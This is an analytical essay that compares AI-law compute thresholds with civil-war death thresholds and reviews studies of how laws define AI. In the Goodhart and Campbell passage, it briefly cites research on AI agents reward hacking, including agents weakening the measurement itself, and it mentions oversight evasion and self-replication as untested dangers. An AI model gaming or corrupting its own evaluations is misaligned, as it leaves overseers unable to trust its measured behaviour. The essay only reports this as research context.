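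Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid if the indicator and the scores adequately reflect the systematized concept. People can check this even if they disagree about the background concept. But they need a systematized concept to check against, and California's has little detail because the statute does not specify what makes a system one of the most advanced.

Some writers on AI have used these ideas, but not to compare compute thresholds with war lists. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems* (2025) uses a version of the four levels to improve tests of AI models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) is closer to law and offers regulators both a conceptual definition of an AI model, which it acknowledges is less suitable for practical use, and an operational one. The conceptual definition is meant to guide revisions of the operational one if the technology changes.

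### Two ways to count wars

The Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded in 1963, produced the list that most other lists of civil wars rely on. In 1982 he and Melvin Small defined a civil war by the features in the table above. They counted resistance as effective if the stronger side's casualties were at least 5% of the weaker side's. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, in Sweden, records an "armed conflict" once there are 25 battle deaths in a year and uses "war" only for years with at least 1,000.

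In *What Is Civil War?*, Sambanis (2004) reviewed these rules and the dozen or so lists scholars had compiled with them. He found nothing "inherently 'right'" about a threshold of 1,000 deaths. The threshold must also specify whether deaths are counted per year or over the whole conflict, as four invented conflicts show.

| Deaths | 1,000 in one year | 1,000 in total | 25 in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
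| 1,200 in a single year | War | War | Armed conflict |
| 600, three years without deaths, then 600 | No war | War | Armed conflict in two separate years |
| 30 a year for 40 years | No war | War | Armed conflict every year |
| 900 in a single year | No war | No war | Armed conflict |

After two decades of use, the people applying the 1,000-death threshold did not agree on what it measured, and even specialists were unsure which version the Correlates of War project used. Sambanis concluded from the project's publications that it had begun with the annual test for civil wars and later dropped it, and that its rules had changed at least three times. As he was finishing his article, Meredith Sarkees of the project wrote to him that it had never dropped the 1,000-death threshold, and that poor editing of one of her articles had misled readers.

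A fixed threshold for deaths also means different things in countries of different sizes. If 500 people die in a country of half a million, one person in a thousand has died. The same share of a country of 20 million is 20,000 people, and every list of wars would include a conflict with that many deaths. Most lists leave out the Dhofar rebellion in Oman (1965 to 1976) because its death toll was low, but Sambanis judged that it did more damage, relative to population, than many wars that scholars routinely count.

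Raising the death threshold slightly would remove few wars from Sambanis's list. It has 145 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, with a median of 19,000 deaths, and only 11 of them caused fewer than 1,500. But the list includes only conflicts that reached the threshold, so it can't show how many fell just short.

### What changes with the rule

Sambanis compared when each list recorded the start of a civil war, country by country, from 1960 to 1993. The lists recorded between 58 and 116 starts. He measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Two editions of the Correlates of War list had a correlation of 0.96, but the list based on Uppsala's data had a correlation of only 0.46 with the newer edition. That correlation rose to 0.69 when he compared whether a country was at war in a given year, instead of whether a war had started that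 year. Scholars disagreed more about when wars began and ended than about whether they had happened.

He then tested whether the choice of list affects what scholars conclude about the causes of war. He ran one statistical model on 12 different codings of when wars began and kept the explanatory data the same, so differences in the results could only come from the coding. In the table, a positive estimate means that a factor raised the risk of war. The factors have different units, so the sizes of the estimates can be compared only within a row.

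| Factor | Range of the 12 estimates | How well the finding held up |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | −0.114 to −0.039 | Richer countries had a lower risk in all 12 |
| Population | 0.076 to 0.116 | Larger countries had a higher risk in all 12 |
| Ethnic diversity | −0.006 to 0.524 | Clear only on the list that includes minor conflicts |
| Oil exports | −0.060 to 0.371 | Clear on only one list |
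| Economic growth | −1.218 to 0.816 | Never clear, and the direction varied |

The result for ethnic diversity is the most instructive, because one team coded both the list of wars and the longer list that adds minor conflicts, and the two lists differ only in the number of deaths required. With the lower threshold, ethnically diverse countries clearly had more conflicts, but with the higher one the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both results could be right, since diverse countries may have more small rebellions without having more large wars. In that case, a scholar's answer depends on whether the question was about small rebellions or large wars.

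Even the finding on population may partly result from the threshold, since a populous country reaches 1,000 deaths more easily. When Sambanis repeated the exercise, this time also counting new wars in countries already at war, the effect of population was unclear on one list, which had a threshold of only 200 deaths.

The results depended even more on the choice of list when Sambanis asked what makes a war continue. Wars in richer countries were less likely to continue from one year to the next on the Uppsala-based list, but more likely to on a list he had compiled earlier with Michael Doyle. A government or aid agency that wanted to shorten wars would draw opposite conclusions from the two lists.

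In later work, Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis built a new list of civil wars for 1945 to 2016. When they used it to replicate several published studies, the results often weakened or disappeared. The new list treats a civil war as something that happens to a whole country, whereas the usual data treat it as a fight between a government and one armed group. They advise scholars to pick the data set whose concept of civil war fits their question. In *Concepts in Context*, Graefrath and Jahn (2025) argue more generally that a definition's assumptions must be consistent with those of the theory it serves.

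So scholars could disagree a good deal about coding and still identify the kinds of country prone to civil war. Their disagreements mattered much more when they asked about timing. This is a warning for legislators, because applying a law always raises the more exacting kind of question. A rough definition might be good enough to study how AI companies behave on average, but a developer needs to know whether a particular model will have to meet the law's requirements on the day it is released.

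### Democracy, yes or no

Sambanis suggested that scholars might do better to record the level of violence in each country and year than to decide whether each conflict is a civil war. Scholars of democracy have long had both yes-or-no measures and measures of degree.

In the 1990s Adam Przeworski and his colleagues devised a yes-or-no rule for classifying countries as democracies. A country qualified if voters chose its government in elections that more than one party contested, and if a ruling party had at some point lost and left office under the same electoral rules. Botswana had held regular multiparty elections since the 1960s, but one party won them all. Nobody could tell whether that party would give up power if it lost, so the coders classed the country as a dictatorship. In 2024 the party lost and left office. Because the rule applies retroactively, it now classes Botswana as a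 democracy for all those years.

The Polity project scores countries from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), so coders can give a doubtful case an intermediate score. But anyone who needs a list of democracies still has to choose a cutoff, and many scholars count countries that score 6 or higher. A country that scores 5 is then grouped with one that scores −10 rather than one that scores 6. Sartori disliked this practice and called it "degreeism". AcaWiki's *Comparing and Miscomparing*, an online summary of his 1991 article, explains the term as putting everything on a continuous scale with arbitrary cut-points.

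Training compute is also a continuous scale with a cut-point. A law could increase duties gradually along that scale, as income tax does, but many duties, such as reporting a safety incident within 15 days, either apply to a company or don't. A legislature can still add steps, as California did with its extra duties for large companies.

A graded measure can also be precise about the wrong thing. Polity rated France as a thorough democracy in the years after 1945, when it still ruled millions of colonial subjects who had little say in their government. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin tried to correct for this by adjusting colonial powers' scores for the size of their colonial populations. Suppose that half of an empire's people live in a democracy that scores 10 and the other half live under colonial rule that scores −10. The average is 0, the score of a half-democratic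 regime, but nobody in the empire lives under one. Sambanis calls it "doubly wrong" to put France in that category, which some theories predict is especially prone to rebellion because half-democratic regimes can neither crush it nor settle grievances peacefully.

### How often coders agree

Sambanis compared lists that follow different rules. Inter-coder reliability is the consistency with which people working independently apply the same rule. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but it can mislead. Suppose two coders read files on 100 conflicts and mark the civil wars, then do the same with another 100 files in which civil wars are rare.

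| | First 100 files | Second 100 files |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say civil war | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first coder says civil war | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second coder says civil war | 3 | 3 |
| Neither says civil war | 54 | 92 |
| Agreement | 94% | 94% |

The coders agree on 94 files each time, but in the second batch nearly all the agreement is about files that neither of them found interesting. At least one coder marked eight of those files as civil wars, and they agreed on only two. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

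kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the second batch, each coder marks 5 files out of 100. If they chose those files at random, they would agree on average on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 of the files. They actually agree on 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. In the first batch, each coder marks 43 files, so chance agreement is about 0.51 and kappa is about 0.88.

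Frontier models are rare, like the civil wars in the second batch. Two officials who agree on how to classify 94% of all AI models may still disagree about most of the models that could plausibly be frontier models. A compute threshold greatly reduces this problem. Officials can still disagree about how much compute was used to train a model, but if they agree on that figure, they will classify the model the same way.

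### Agreeing on the wrong thing

High reliability shows that a rule is workable, but it is poor evidence that the rule is accurate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, explains why by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. Random errors make repeated measurements differ, which lowers reliability. Systematic errors push every measurement in the same direction, so the measurements can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

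The Correlates of War project, for example, originally left out the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya, from 1952 to 1955. It counted a colonial war only if the colonial power itself had lost 1,000 people in battle, and Britain's side lost 591. Any number of coders could have checked the British records and reached the same answer, because the rule excluded Kenyan deaths. The project added the war in 1994, after it had begun to count deaths on the other side. More careful coding under the old rule would never have led to that correction, which required asking what the count was supposed to measure.

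Agreement between lists can be misleading too. Most of the projects Sambanis reviewed did little historical research of their own and relied heavily on the Correlates of War, so they may have copied its mistakes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the same point about evidence from AI systems. Indicators may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement supports a measure only if there is a good explanation of why they measure the right thing.

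A whole field might even use the wrong category. *What is a civil war?*, a paper in the World Bank's collection, argues that scholars have mislabelled most large-scale violence in Africa as civil war, when it better fits the term "regional war complexes", which extend across borders. If so, lists of civil wars could agree completely and still describe that violence badly.

Replacing compute with a test of what models can do would not automatically solve the problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sorts 194,955 questions from public AI benchmarks by the capabilities that matter under the EU AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and another 31% concerned how reliably it performs. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A regulator could therefore score models consistently on these benchmarks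 without measuring the dangers that worry many supporters of frontier AI laws.

### What carries over to compute thresholds

A compute threshold shares the main advantage of a death threshold, which is that people who disagree about the underlying concept can check the same number. Compute is easier to work with in one respect, because a developer has records of its own training runs, whereas historians may never know how many people died in a remote war. GovAI's *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that need oversight, partly because it is quantifiable, available early and verifiable by outsiders.

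Both kinds of threshold are somewhat arbitrary, and drafters lose little by admitting it. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* criticises AI safety frameworks for setting specific numbers without rigorous justification, and social scientists would partly agree. Sambanis could not justify choosing 1,000 deaths over 900, but he could justify a range. He thought that any threshold from 500 to 1,000 deaths fits the common understanding that a civil war causes major destruction. A threshold of 5 deaths would not fit it. Legislators could similarly defend a range for training compute and pick a round number within it. However, California's threshold is ten times the EU's, while the top of Sambanis's range is only twice the bottom, so the gap between the two laws is harder to dismiss as a choice between equally good round numbers.

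Comparability also matters in both fields. Scholars can combine their findings if they count the same wars, and a developer can do one calculation for several governments if those governments count the same operations. In March 2026, New York replaced parts of its definition of a frontier model with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. But a legislature needs comparability over time less than a historian does. If the Correlates of War project raised its threshold every few years without recoding earlier wars, nobody could use its list to tell whether war was becoming more common. A legislature can raise a law's threshold whenever the old one stops serving its purpose, provided developers get enough notice.

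### Where the comparison fails

Scholars who doubt a threshold can try another. Sambanis used 12 codings in one article and recommended that others run the same kind of check. He also marked 20 of the wars on his own list as ambiguous and let readers decide whether to drop them. Before passing a law, a legislature can similarly apply several possible thresholds to existing models and see which developers each would cover. Once the law is in force, only one threshold applies, and a developer just above it can't ask to be judged by another. The EU's rebuttable presumption is the nearest legal equivalent to marking a case as ambiguous, since it lets the developer argue against its classification.

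Mistakes also have different consequences in research and in law. A few wrongly coded wars add some error to an average over thousands of country-years, and a scholar can recode them later, as happened with the Mau Mau rebellion. Wrongly classifying a model imposes needless duties on a company or leaves the public without protection. A legislature can correct the definition for the future, but it can hardly demand a safety plan for a model that came out two years ago.

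The largest difference is that developers can react to a legal definition, whereas rebel commanders don't stop fighting at 999 deaths to keep a conflict off a political scientist's list. For example, a developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations can look up what California requires above 10^26 and make the run slightly smaller to avoid those requirements.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of problem in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. As *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology puts it, people who know how they are assessed start to optimise for the measure instead of the objective behind it. The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the same decade. He warned that the more a number influences decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort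 the activity it is meant to monitor. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI agents, uses Goodhart's name for the case where an agent works toward an imperfect measure, and Campbell's for the case where it also spends effort on weakening the measurement itself.

A developer could report less compute by training a smaller model, or by training the model it wanted and choosing an estimation method that gives a lower figure. The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a developer whose true total was slightly above 10^25 might honestly report one slightly below. An outsider could not tell from the published figure alone whether the company had changed its training or its estimation method.

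*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) gives a name, "boundary compliance", to conduct that falls just inside a legal line. In its notation, θ is the legal threshold, r is the riskiness of a firm's conduct, and ε is a small margin:

0 ≤ θ − r ≤ ε

With training compute in place of risk, a threshold of 10^26 operations and a margin of 5%, the condition picks out models trained with between 0.95 × 10^26 and 10^26 operations. An unusually large number of models in that band would suggest that developers were aiming for it. Economists have found this pattern in France, where several labour laws start to apply at 50 employees and an unusually large number of firms have 49. The paper also hypothesises that routine updates to a rule can start a cycle in which firms move to each new threshold and regulators move it again.

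Some reactions to a threshold are harmless, such as learning to train an equally safe model with less computing, which saves electricity. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* describes less welcome reactions. Developers could move computing to countries with laxer rules or prefer efficient models that are harder to inspect, though the article does not show that companies have done either. A model's position below a threshold also does not show why it is there, since developers have strong commercial reasons to use less computing whatever the law says.

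Social science measures come under the same pressures when people use them to make decisions. The World Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, a ranking of countries by how easy they made it to run a company. Governments cared about their positions because investors read the ranking. The Bank ended it in 2021, after investigators found that staff had improperly changed the data for China and Saudi Arabia, among others. Lists of wars have been fairly safe from this because little depends on them. Similarly, the less developers gain by staying below a compute threshold, the longer it will remain informative. If crossing it only means publishing a report, few companies will redesign a model to avoid it. The pressure will be greatest where the duties are most expensive, and legislators tend to reserve those duties for the models they most want to cover.

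## Reviews, surveys and classification tests of AI definitions

A developer can calculate whether a model is above a compute threshold, but general AI laws define "AI system" in words, so no calculation can settle whether a program is one. Researchers have mostly evaluated these definitions by reading them and looking for faults. A few have asked people which technologies they would call AI, or have tried to classify software that companies use.

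### The Wayne Law Review survey

Weitzel collected 100 policies from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies for *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the Wayne Law Review. He found them through news reports, policy trackers, law firms' client alerts and country-by-country searches, and focused on policies already in place that dealt specifically with AI. He does not claim the sample is complete. He coded every word of each definition by hand, grouping words with similar meanings, such as "learning" and "adapting".

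| What the policy contains | Policies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| What AI runs on, such as a machine | 48 |
| The word "system" or an equivalent | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Producing output | 42 |
| Resemblance to humans | 36 |
| Objectives or goals | 33 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| A particular architecture, such as statistical modelling | 17 |
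| No definition of AI | 32 |

The 68 policies that define AI contain about five of these elements on average. Weitzel concludes that a quarter of the jurisdictions define AI broadly enough to include a dollar-store calculator, and that another third have no definition. The one-third figure is a share of policies, although he also gives it as a share of jurisdictions. The two shares can differ because some governments have several policies in the sample, including the United States with 15.

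A missing definition is often harmless. Weitzel's 32 documents include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety, and a declaration by G20 ministers. Neither imposes duties on companies, so neither needs to specify which companies it covers. A missing definition matters more in binding laws, and Weitzel found examples in China and Taiwan. He suggests that the drafters may have wanted to leave officials some discretion.

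The sundial qualifies because of the word "engineered". Australia's government described AI as an "engineered system", and a dictionary defines "engineered" as designed and built using scientific principles. Sundials use principles of astronomy. Similarly, a $20 wristwatch is "machine-based", since even a lever is a simple machine. These arguments each address a single element of a definition, and Weitzel accepts that the other elements can narrow it. For example, a requirement that the system learn from data would exclude the sundial and the watch. Whether a definition covers a calculator therefore depends on how someone reads all its parts together. Weitzel did the coding alone, so his figure of a quarter is one lawyer's judgement, and another lawyer might reach a different figure.

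The calculator test measures accuracy, that is, whether a definition matches what people normally mean by AI. A definition that plainly covered every calculator would fail the test but still be workable, since everyone would classify calculators the same way. Weitzel also calls many definitions vague, which is a complaint about workability. His best evidence is that nearly half the policies use the word "system" and none of them defines it.

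He imagines an app that hires outdoor workers, a use the EU treats as high-risk. The app checks a weather app to estimate how many workers it will need each day. If the two apps are one system, the makers of the weather app could have duties because of a product they have never heard of. Limiting a system to one machine would not work, because programs now run across many machines and one machine runs many unrelated programs. Limiting it to one owner would not work either, because most software imports code that strangers wrote and maintain. Two careful officials could easily disagree about where the hiring system ends, but they would probably agree about the calculator.

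It is also unclear how much harm over-inclusion does. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties depend on a system's use, so a calculator that met the definition would usually trigger none. Weitzel argues that vague wording has driven business away from the EU. He cites companies that held back products there, and figures showing that private investment in European AI flattened in 2021, after the Commission proposed the Act. He concedes that industry might have complained about any law, but blames this one's content because some of the same business leaders have called for regulation elsewhere. But the companies were reacting to the whole regulatory environment, and the investment figures do not separate the effect of the definition from that of the duties.

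The 68 definitions are not independent of one another. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) sorts the influential ones into four families, which began with a US defence act of 2018, a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries), a US bill of 2019 on automated decisions, and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Drafters often copied wording wholesale between laws with very different goals. The use of the word "system" in 48 policies is therefore weaker evidence for that word than 48 independent choices would be.

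Copying can also move a definition from a law it suits to one it doesn't. The 2018 defence act has five alternative definitions of AI, broad enough to include almost any clever system. They gave the Department of Defense a shared vocabulary and helped to justify research budgets, and covering too much did little harm for those purposes. If a law used the same definitions to require companies to audit their software, the excess coverage would be expensive.

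### Scoring definitions

Computer scientists and colleagues in Britain and Brazil have tried to replace this kind of case-by-case reading with a scoring system called VADER, short for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation". *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) lists seven premises that a definition of AI should satisfy. A definition that satisfies all seven gets the top grade, "appropriate for regulation". Otherwise the grade depends on which premise it violates.

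| A definition should | Grade if it does not |
|---|---|
| Avoid naming technologies that may become obsolete | Revision needed |
| Neither favour nor burden particular sectors of the market | Critical risk |
| Use only unambiguous technical terms | Revision needed |
| Use objective terms | Revision needed |
| Exclude things from outside computing | Critical risk |
| Exclude computing that is not AI | Critical risk |
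| Include all AI techniques | Revision needed |

To check the last three premises, Bezerra and colleagues compiled examples of AI techniques, other kinds of computing and work from other fields, then asked which ones each definition would cover. The OECD's 2019 definition, for instance, applies to a machine-based system that can make decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". A thermostat and the governor on a steam engine both do that. None of the seven definitions they scored got the top grade.

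| Definition | Main faults, according to Bezerra and colleagues | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Covers thermostats and business dashboards, misses generative AI | Critical risk |
| OECD, 2023 | Adds generative AI but still covers thermostats | Critical risk |
| US executive order, 2023 | Has the faults of the OECD's 2019 text | Critical risk |
| US Algorithmic Accountability Act (a bill) | Covers statistics and ordinary data processing | Critical risk |
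| EU AI Act, 2021 draft | Covers statistics and all mathematical optimisation | Critical risk in the text, revision needed in the summary table |
| UK bill, 2023 | Covers too much and relies on the subjective phrase "cognitive abilities" | Critical risk |
| Brazilian bill, 2023 | Misses search techniques and generative AI | Revision needed |

The two grades for the EU's draft are probably a slip. Under the framework's rules, the draft should get "critical risk" because it violates both premises against covering too much. But the slip raises the question of whether others applying the seven premises would reach the same grades. Bezerra and colleagues did the grading themselves, and deciding that "cognitive abilities" is subjective takes judgement.

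The grades also depend on which mistakes the framework treats as worse. A definition that covers a thermostat poses a "critical risk", while one that omits a whole branch of AI only needs revision. As a result, Brazil's bill got the best undisputed grade although it missed generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, whose release had sped up much of this legislation. A regulator worried about chatbots would rank the bills differently. Bezerra and colleagues mainly want to protect ordinary software, engineering and statistics from needless regulation, and their framework does that consistently.

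VADER therefore measures how accurately a definition describes AI. The thermostat counts against a definition because textbooks don't class it as AI, whether or not it could hurt anyone. Schuett's requirements instead measure over-inclusion against the purpose of the law. As a remedy, Bezerra and colleagues propose a list of techniques that only AI uses. The list would exclude the thermostat but would need updating as techniques changed, which is hard to reconcile with their own first premise. The EU's drafters, by contrast, dropped their own list of techniques from the final text.

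The American bill regulates any computation that serves as a basis for a decision, whatever the technique. VADER marks this breadth as a critical risk, but it also made the definition more durable. The OECD had to revise its definition when generative AI spread after 2022, while the bill's approach, according to Cavello and colleagues, needed no update.

### What researchers call AI

The OECD's 2019 definition failed Bezerra and colleagues' test, but Krafft, Young and colleagues had earlier offered it as an example for policymakers to follow in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019). Breadth was a strength under their criteria: a definition should cover both technology already in use and future systems, be understandable to people without expert knowledge, and be usable by agencies in reporting and oversight.

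They had begun by asking 98 AI researchers in 2019, without supplying a definition, whether each of six technologies was based on AI. The second column of the table gives the share who at least somewhat agreed. The third, calculated from that share, gives the chance that two researchers picked at random would give the same answer, counting everyone who did not agree as a "no". For the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, that chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

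| Technology | Called it AI | Chance that two researchers match |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | 93% | 87% |
| Licence plate readers | 80% | 68% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% | 62% |
| Roomba | 60% | 52% |
| Infrared camera | 11% | 80% |
| Binoculars | 0% | 100% |

Krafft and colleagues saw "a large degree of consensus" on everything except the Roomba. This partly supports the case for workability, because researchers who had never settled on a definition still classified most of the examples the same way. The agreement is weaker when judged by the standard a law needs. A multi-rater kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.49 for the six technologies and about 0.35 without the binoculars, which are clearly not AI. A definition might have increased agreement, but the survey could not test that because it asked only about the term "AI", without defining it.

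Other groups classify the same technologies differently. In earlier research in Seattle, members of the same team found that city employees did not regard licence plate readers or photo comparison software as AI. If a city required its departments to report their use of "AI" without defining the term, officials might omit these two surveillance tools, which most AI researchers would include. Evidence of such disagreements rarely comes from observing people at work, as it did here.

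Krafft and colleagues also compared how the two groups define AI. They distinguished definitions that compare machines with people from those that describe rational behaviour, such as choosing good actions to reach a goal. In a second survey, 65% of 86 researchers preferred the rational kind. The team also read 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019. Fifteen gave no definition, and 57% of the definitions in the others emphasised resemblance to humans. The team worried that such definitions would draw attention to imaginary humanlike machines and away from tools like licence plate readers.

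That was before ChatGPT, and policy definitions have changed since. Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, compared several prominent ones and classed most as rational. Weitzel's larger sample suggests a slower change, since 36 of his 68 definitions (53%) mention some human attribute. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because Weitzel counted any mention, Krafft and colleagues coded the main emphasis, and Dahlke picked well-known texts. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* traces most definitions in regulations and standards to the OECD's work, so the OECD's influence probably explains much of the shift.

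Dahlke points out that governments whose definitions agree in theory still differ on which technologies meet them. His example is linear regression, the standard statistical method of fitting a line to data. A regression program takes in data, minimises an error and improves with more data, so it could count as AI if its goal is to produce an estimate. It does not count if the goal is to form its own model of the world, because a person has already chosen which factors go into it. Some newer kinds of regression select the factors automatically and fall somewhere in between. Governments have thus nearly agreed on the principle while still disagreeing about cases, the reverse of what Sunstein expected people to do.

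### The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

A rough legal definition of AI can be adequate if the law then sorts the systems it covers. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how organisations decide which systems need extra oversight and found three basic models.

The Switch is a yes-or-no test. In 2020 the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, described AI systems as computer-controlled systems that act with some autonomy and adapt to their context. A system has to meet both conditions, so the definition excludes a program that merely organises information for a human expert. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch includes "the entire political and economic environment" around a system's use in its definition. This may be a good way to study AI, but it can't serve as a Switch because it doesn't separate systems that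 qualify from those that don't.

The Ladder sorts uses by risk. A German government commission proposed five levels in 2018, from uses with almost no potential for harm, which would need no special measures, to uses so harmful that the state should ban them. The Matrix describes each system along several dimensions at once. The OECD's version has four dimensions: context of use, data, model and task.

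| Model | What a regulator has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Write a few conditions that decide whether the rules apply | One line across a continuous range will cover too much or too little |
| Ladder | Set risk levels, and the rules for placing each use on one | Someone has to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm in advance |
| Matrix | Collect several kinds of information and set requirements for each combination | It takes a lot of expert time and dates quickly |

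The number of combinations in the Matrix grows quickly as dimensions are added. Four dimensions with only three possible values each would give a regulator 81 combinations to consider. With the Ladder, managers who assess their own projects may prefer a low level to avoid extra scrutiny.

Mökander and colleagues judge the models by their fitness for purpose, simplicity and durability. They think no model does best on all three, and they base their ratings on argument rather than trials. They deliberately leave out legal classification. They note that a company can tolerate some ambiguity about which of its projects an ethics policy covers, whereas a court has to decide exactly what a law applies to.

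Their scheme still helps explain the EU's approach, which they describe as a Switch (the definition of an AI system) followed by a Ladder (the risk categories). In such a law, an over-inclusive Switch does limited damage as long as people can apply the Ladder, because the risk categories then exclude the calculator even though it meets the definition.

### Classifying real systems

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reports an attempt to do so while the Act was still a draft. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, took 106 systems from a public library of business applications, in areas from purchasing to human resources. With partner companies, it had turned the draft rules into four questions. Is this an AI system as the Act defines it? If so, is it within the Act's scope? Does the Act prohibit it? If not, is it high-risk?

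| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%, depending on how regulators decided the unclear cases. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The answers were fairly clear in human resources, where 9 of 10 systems were high-risk, and in marketing and sales, where 13 of 14 were low-risk. In accounting and finance, 7 of 10 were unclear.

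A company could be certain that its product was an AI system and still not know what the Act required of it, because the product's risk class was unclear. All 106 systems got past the first question, whether they were AI systems, and the main causes of doubt that appliedAI lists concern the high-risk categories. For example, the law requires banks to look for money laundering, and it was unclear whether a bank's detection software would count as acting "on behalf of" the authorities, which could make it a law enforcement system. Software that predicts when a machine will break down is often not part of the machine, so it was unclear whether it could be one of the machine's "safety components". Neither question depends on the definition of AI.

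The exercise also does not prove that the definition of an AI system works. The 106 systems came from a library of AI applications, so the sample had few if any cases that would test the definition, such as elaborate spreadsheets or ordinary statistical tools. A fair test would need many of them.

The 40% figure also calls for caution. It is the share of systems that one working group could not classify, and appliedAI and its partners had an interest in showing that the draft needed to be clearer. They learned in discussions with the EU institutions that most of the unclear cases might fall into the lower-risk class, so some of the doubt may have come from companies and officials reading the draft differently rather than from the text itself. appliedAI did not measure how often people independently classifying the same system would agree, but it asked the institutions, "Do different people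 agree with each other?"

The collection had grown to 641 systems by September 2024, according to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets* later applied the risk classes to AI startups. Both begin with products that someone has already called AI. The risk classes remained difficult to apply after the Act became law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft more than three years after appliedAI's test, with public comment open until July 23, 2026.

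*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, is the only one of these studies in which a large group of practitioners worked with the final Act's definition. The researchers built an online tool that leads users through the classification, and 78 employees of a global company tried it. The first 11 each worked through one of their own AI projects, sharing their screens while at least two observers took notes. The other 67 used the tool alone while it logged how long they spent on each question and which help pages they opened.

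One question is whether the user's system generates outputs from input data, makes decisions with some autonomy and "infers responses rather than following only fixed rules". If the user answers no, the tool classifies the system as out of scope, so unlike appliedAI's exercise, it gives a definite result for software that is not AI. Schnitzer and colleagues found that participants had trouble interpreting the legal definitions and the Act's scope, and that clear explanations and worked examples helped considerably.

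This is direct evidence about workability, but only for the Act's rules as the tool presents them. Two legal experts had checked the tool's wording, but an employee who can answer a simplified question might still struggle with the statute. The study recorded how people coped with the questions and felt about the tool, not whether two people would classify the same system the same way. Schnitzer and colleagues mention an earlier study, by Hanif and colleagues, that examined whether people without legal training could classify systems accurately. Its early results were somewhat encouraging, but it used a draft of the Act.

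None of these studies asked several officials to classify the same borderline programs and compared their answers. Such a trial would be cheap, because ten officials and fifty program descriptions would be enough to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, and to show which words in the definition cause disagreement.

### Disputes over coverage

Lawyers disagree about whether programs that follow rules written by people count as AI. The EU Act's preamble excludes systems that rely only on rules "defined solely by natural persons". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) takes this to exclude traditional rule-based software, even when it is complex and risky, with a possible exception for expert systems that draw elaborate inferences from a store of knowledge. It cites another commentator who considers the question open and thinks the Act should cover complex rule-based systems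 because they can be as opaque as other AI.

One disputed case is a program that applies thousands of handwritten rules to decide who gets a welfare benefit. Its status matters because wrongly refusing someone money does the same harm even if a human wrote the rules. The disagreement is also partly about accuracy. One side relies on the Act's wording, while the other considers its purpose, as Fuller did with the truck in the park. Clearer wording would settle which systems the Act covers, but not whether it should cover them.

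Apart from this group, the reviewers' complaints have little to do with actual disputes. The sundial, the thermostat and the weather app are thought experiments. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* looked for real cases in which definitions had mattered and found arguments about where a model ends and a system begins. In China, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible rather than the maker of the underlying model because features they had added brought out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the collection and use of personal data for training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may have remained in the model.

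The third case is Clearview AI, an American company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Clearview argued that its algorithm was separate from its database and therefore neutral. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ. None of the three outcomes depended on whether the software was AI.

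This is only weak evidence that broad definitions do no harm. Many of the texts that Weitzel and Bezerra and colleagues reviewed were strategies, declarations or bills, and a company has no reason to go to court over a definition that gives it no duties. A cautious company may also comply with a law that does not apply to it, and no dispute would then reveal the burden.

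## How the European definition of an AI system was drafted

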